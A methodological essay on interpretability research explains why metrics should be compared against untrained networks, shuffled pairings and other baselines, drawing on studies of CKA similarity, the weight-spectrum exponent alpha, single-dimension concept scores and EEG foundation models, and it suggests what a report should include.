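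After the correction, all 204 pairs of models were still more similar in overall geometry than their shuffled versions at the 5% level, on both kinds of measure. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. The evidence that this similarity grows as models improve did weaken. But a correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA, though weaker than 0.86, is not obviously zero, so Gröger and colleagues' phrase "largely disappears" fits some measures better than others.

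The agreement on neighbours doesn't extend to exact distances. Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA in which only very close inputs count as similar. The raw scores were near 1.0, but for most pairs of models they were no higher than shuffling would produce. Under this definition, each input is similar to almost nothing but itself, so any two networks produce nearly the same table of similarities.

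Shuffling the pairs tests whether two networks have anything in common, but it doesn't show whether they learned it. In another experiment, Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through unrelated networks with random weights. Raw CKA rose with width, while the corrected score stayed at zero. But those inputs had no structure, unlike photographs and texts. Random layers roughly preserve the distances between inputs, so two untrained vision models would probably both place nearly identical photographs close together, and this would register as real similarity in the shuffling test.

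This is less of a problem when one network processes text and the other processes images, because they don't share an input. Some overlap could still arise without learning, for example if two photographs of the same building have captions with many of the same words. Running the corrected test on untrained models of each size would show how much of the neighbour overlap depends on training, and whether any of its increase comes from size alone.

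## Interpreting and reporting the result

A metric that shows no gap between trained and untrained models may still be accurate. Even if the gap is wide, the metric may measure something other than what its name suggests.

### Four reasons for a missing gap

The table gives a hypothetical metric for each cause of a failure, with its scores on a trained and an untrained network.

| Cause | Hypothetical metric | Trained | Untrained | How to check |
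|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fitted part can match almost anything | "Planning score": how well a large non-linear probe predicts a game-playing network's later moves | 0.93 | 0.92 | Refit the probe to arbitrary moves; the score stays high |
| The untrained network has the property | "Position score": how well a linear probe reads a word's place in the sentence | 0.90 | 0.90 | Refit the probe to arbitrary labels; the score collapses |
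| An average hides the difference | "Readability score": the average over all latents of a sparse autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.86 | Compare the latents one by one or in groups |
| Scores are at the ceiling | "Grammar score": the share of easy sentence pairs that a probe judges correctly | 0.99 | 0.98 | Use harder sentences |

Neither the planning score nor the position score separates the trained network from the untrained one, but the two failures call for different responses. The planning probe would score well whatever the network contained, so its score is uninformative. The position probe detects a real property of both networks, and its result is misread only if that property is attributed to training. Researchers could still use the position score to check whether later layers lose information about word order.

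The readability score resembles the result of Heap and colleagues, whose trained and random models had similar averages even though only the trained one had many latents for broader patterns. On the grammar score, the trained network makes half as many errors even though the gap is only 0.01. Researchers can easily check for both problems because they already have the individual scores and know the maximum, so it makes sense to do this before refitting anything.

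Several causes can act together, and a real gap can also go unnoticed because researchers ran too few untrained networks.

### What a pass allows

A pass shows that training changed the score. Training changes many things about a network, including the size of its weights, and any of them may affect the metric.

Suppose someone defines a "knowledge score" as the average absolute value of a network's weights. The score is 0.020 for untrained networks and 0.030 for a trained one. With a million weights, the average barely varies between random draws, so the trained network's score is more than 600 standard deviations above the untrained mean. But a network that had memorised random labels might score just as high.

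A re-randomised model with weights of the same size would expose this metric, since it would get the same score as the trained one. Another check is to change the weights without changing what the network computes. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, use a network with two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and a ReLU step between them. For any positive number b,

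W₂ · ReLU(W₁x) = (W₂/b) · ReLU(bW₁x)

The two versions of the network give the same output for every input, so they have the same knowledge. But if both matrices have the same number of weights, with an average size of 0.03, setting b to 10 changes the averages to 0.3 and 0.003, which raises the knowledge score about fivefold.

For claims about a specific ability, researchers also need cases in which the metric should stay low. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes such tests for circuits and features. They check whether a proposed mechanism still applies when the wording changes, fails on closely matched cases where it should not apply, and leaves other behaviour intact. Comparison with an untrained network can't replace these tests, because the trained and untrained networks differ in every ability at once.

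*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes sensitivity to randomised weights as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. For metrics in general, this sensitivity is also not sufficient for correctness, but it isn't necessary either, because the position score is correct without being sensitive to training.

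### A metric computed from weights alone

The knowledge score is invented, but researchers do use metrics computed from the weights alone. One of the best known is α, the exponent of a power law fitted to the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. Its proponents consider a layer well trained if α is between 2 and 6, and underfitted if α is higher. Rescaling a layer leaves α essentially unchanged, so the equation above does not rule it out.

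Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. Each layer's average α was between 3.8 and 4.8. They also drew 10,000 random versions of one layer, and only a small share had an α between 2 and 6. So for that layer, α separates trained weights from most random ones.

They then replaced one layer at a time and measured accuracy again. Resetting a layer to its own starting weights lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points in the third, fourth and fifth layers, but by 39.9 points in the first. New random weights in any layer lowered it by about 87 points, to chance level. The values of α covered a similar range in all these cases, so α could not be used to tell which replacements had badly damaged accuracy.

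Larger models gave the same result. In ResNet34, an image classifier, many re-randomised layers had an α in the good range even though the network's accuracy was close to chance. In a vision transformer, many had an α far outside that range, but accuracy hardly fell. The rank correlation between α and accuracy was 0.006 for ResNet34 and −0.036 for the vision transformer. GPT-2 and its larger version also showed almost no relationship between α and performance.

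These correlations are weaker evidence against α than they seem. Once a layer has random weights, its α depends only on the layer's shape and the random draw, so it cannot reflect how much the rest of the network needs that layer. The result shows that α cannot identify important layers in this way, but it does not directly test the claim that α helps rank different trained models.

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks while holding α at 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy between the groups. A network can therefore learn this task without an α in the good range. All three groups did worse than networks trained without the restriction (the 18–20 group reached 90.2%), which the researchers attribute to the restriction itself. The test used only small networks and handwritten digits, so α could still be informative for large language models.

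### A search for readable dimensions

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for concepts in single activations, which they call dimensions. They kept only whether each activation was positive or negative. If an activation is positive for a share p₁ of a concept's words and a share p₀ of all other tokens, its score is

score = ½ + ½ · |p₁ − p₀|

An activation that is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of other tokens scores 0.8. Each concept gets the score of its best dimension and counts as found if that score is at least 0.75. The table compares the results for three trained language models with those for untrained versions, averaged over about 175 concepts.

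| Model | Trained | Untrained | Gap | Concepts found, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0.160 | 0 of 175 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0.193 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 0.165 | 11 of 175 |

Nalagatla and colleagues attribute the untrained models' scores above 0.50 to similarities between the input embeddings, which persist through the random layers. This explanation works only if the embeddings place "cat" closer to "dog" than to "tax". But they describe the untrained models as having random weights, and random embeddings contain no such similarities.

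The search for the best dimension is a simpler explanation. With 50 words per concept, the score of an unrelated dimension has a standard deviation of about 0.035. Qwen has 2,560 dimensions, and the best score among that many unrelated dimensions is typically about 3.7 standard deviations above 0.50, or 0.63. The paper's main results include a similar figure for random sets of 50 tokens in the trained models, where the score that only 5% of sets exceed is between 0.63 and 0.65.

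Chance is therefore enough to explain the untrained scores of Gemma and Qwen. Mistral's untrained score is somewhat higher, possibly because its smaller vocabulary leaves fewer usable words per concept, which would make dimensions that score well by chance more common. The comparison between 0.63 and the untrained scores is approximate. The trained models score higher in the main results than in this control (0.877 versus 0.763 for Gemma), so the two experiments may differ in other ways.

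The gap between trained and untrained models doesn't depend on this explanation, since the search covers the same number of dimensions in both. However, there was only one untrained version of each model, so the spread between random draws is unknown. A gap of 0.16 or more in all three models is still good evidence that training made single dimensions more informative about these concepts. A separate test, using a random rotation of the trained activations, is needed to tell whether the network's own dimensions are more readable than mixtures of them.

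The paper also includes a pattern that failed the check. Nalagatla and colleagues plotted all the activations across the layers for 20 prompts and saw a lattice of diamonds. Untrained language, image and audio models produced it too. The researchers concluded that training creates only finer structure within the lattice, not the lattice itself.

### What to put in a report

Mechanistic Validity's template is a good starting point. It includes the observed score, the two baselines, the range of published results, the gap between the score and each baseline, and a sentence on what the score means. Its example has no gaps because neither baseline has been computed yet.

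The template calls the difference between trained and untrained scores the "learning contribution". That name is too strong, because the fitted part and the training can raise a score together. The template also omits how researchers built the untrained models and whether they repeated every search on them. Mechanistic Validity's formal specification has two requirements that the template lacks, which are scores at several levels of flexibility and separate data for finding and testing a circuit.

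The short table below gives a fuller report for the earlier example of a trained network that scores 0.48. All figures are hypothetical.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Fresh initialisations by the original recipe, embeddings included; same prompts |
| Number of draws | 20 untrained networks; 100 random vectors in the trained network |
| Trained score | 0.48 |
| Untrained scores | Mean 0.22, standard deviation 0.04, highest 0.31 |
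| Random-vector scores | Mean 0.29, standard deviation 0.03 |
| Gap to untrained networks | 0.26, p = 0.048 |
| Repeated selection | Best of 12 layers, chosen separately for every network |
| Flexibility | Linear map; the gap is 0.25 with a small non-linear map and 0.02 with a large one |
| Claim supported | Training raised the match to the proposed algorithm on this task, under maps of limited flexibility |

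A report should state where the random parts used as a control came from, because they may share the property that researchers are testing for, and the baseline figure alone would not reveal this. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identifies three or four attention heads in each of three language models that help to continue repeated sequences, and compares disabling them with disabling random heads from the same layers. Disabling random heads did not lower accuracy in two of the models. In the third, OLMoE 1B-7B, it cut accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%, while disabling the chosen heads cut it to zero. The paper attributes the drop from disabling random heads to the layers they came from, which contain many other heads with a similar role.

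The selection method can also change a conclusion. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) tested models pretrained on electrical recordings from the scalp. Choosing the best layer by its test score, instead of on separate validation data, raised that layer's result by 0.034 on average. In 9 of 36 cases, it reversed whether the best layer or the output layer did better. More generally, *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends giving a baseline the same tuning as the method under study.

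The last entry should name the task, because the gap may not hold on another task. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compared a pretrained model with three untrained versions. On one dataset, the pretrained model scored 0.793 and the untrained versions scored between 0.687 and 0.696. On another, the pretrained model scored lower than the untrained versions. The paper concludes that the benefit of pretraining depends on the task.

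A failed control belongs in the report, and it can lead to a narrower claim that holds. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a way to detect fine-tuning, meaning further training on example answers, from changes in a sparse autoencoder's latents. The detection still worked when the researchers replaced the autoencoder's learned directions with random ones. They therefore do not present it as evidence about learned features, and they disclose that they tried only one set of random directions. A practical benefit is that the detector does not need a trained autoencoder.

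Researchers who have not run the baselines can say so. Mechanistic Validity suggests the wording "Reliable; baseline gap not established" for a score that is stable but has no baselines.

### Cost and access

The checks that take the least compute use data researchers already have. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling stored activations, without running the network again. Comparing against untrained networks takes more compute but doesn't require training any networks.

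Some useful items to report require no experiment. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026), which concerns explanations of genomic models, ends with a checklist of four such items. One is the chance level for every overlap score, along with a chance-adjusted score.

Access is a harder problem than cost because many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that returns text. Outsiders cannot randomise such a model's weights or read its activations, but they can still shuffle scores, change the input or compare the model with a trivial system.

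*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) uses saved scores to test whether models that accept images need the image to answer a benchmark's questions. For 20.2% of the questions, the image did not raise the models' average accuracy. To find out how often this would happen by chance, the researchers shuffled the scores models got without images across questions, using the same shuffle for every model. Over 999 shuffles, this share averaged 17.0% and never reached 20.2% (p = 0.001).

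The real excess was only 3.2 percentage points. Of the 303 questions with no gain, every model got the same 164 wrong both with and without the image. These questions may be too hard, so the 20.2% does not mean that a fifth of the benchmark can be answered from text alone.

Random text can serve as another control. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) studies how worked examples in a prompt change a model's activations. A longer prompt changes them too, whatever it contains, so the paper compares the examples with random text of the same length. This takes one extra run per example. The study requires access to the model's activations, but someone without it could make the same comparison using the model's answers.

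None of these controls shows what training added to a closed model. Outsiders can test the metric itself by running it on an open model and its untrained version, but only the developer, or someone else with access to the weights, can compare the closed model with its own untrained version.

### How often researchers run these checks

*Baseline Separation* calls its criterion the most commonly violated in the current literature but gives no count of violations. The available surveys cover related practices, so they provide only indirect evidence for this claim.

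Lin and Liu found that seven of the ten interpretability papers they examined had no test that could have shown the main claim to be false, and the other three had only a partial one. They chose the papers deliberately and did not count how many used untrained baselines, so these figures cannot show how common such baselines are.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. Only four reported more than one training run or a spread across runs. Of 73 claims about the benefit of a design choice, 19 (26%) came with a controlled comparison with and without that choice. These reports cover model building, where extra training runs are very expensive, so researchers may repeat less expensive analyses more often than these figures suggest.

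The most direct evidence comes from a study of EEG models by Jeon and colleagues. They report that most papers introducing such models lack three controls: an untrained version of the same network, a simple baseline based on the strength of brain waves, and a layer chosen without looking at test scores. When they added all three, untrained networks matched or beat pretrained ones for half of the models on sleep and emotion tasks. No model beat the simple baseline on recognising emotions or imagined movements. When they trained each network fully on the task, pretraining improved scores by more than twice the standard deviation between seeds in only 5 of 30 combinations of model and dataset.

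Researchers who know about a check don't always use it. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* describes a paper whose guidelines require a random baseline for importance scores, but some of that paper's own scores lack one. Automatic reminders might help. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit provides evidence for each item on a list. Such a tool can flag a missing baseline, but a baseline that is present may still be badly built.

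### Exploratory work

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them, from its statistical framework. It also exempts studies of how useful explanations are to people. The exemption for exploratory work is reasonable, because a researcher who looks through hundreds of latents for ideas would gain little from running 20 untrained networks for each one. It no longer applies once someone cites one of those latents as a finding.

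The later test needs new data, because the exploration has already selected whatever looked best. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes registering a prediction before the test data exist. When he applied this to small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet the thresholds he had set in advance. One that met them predicted with an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 newly trained networks.
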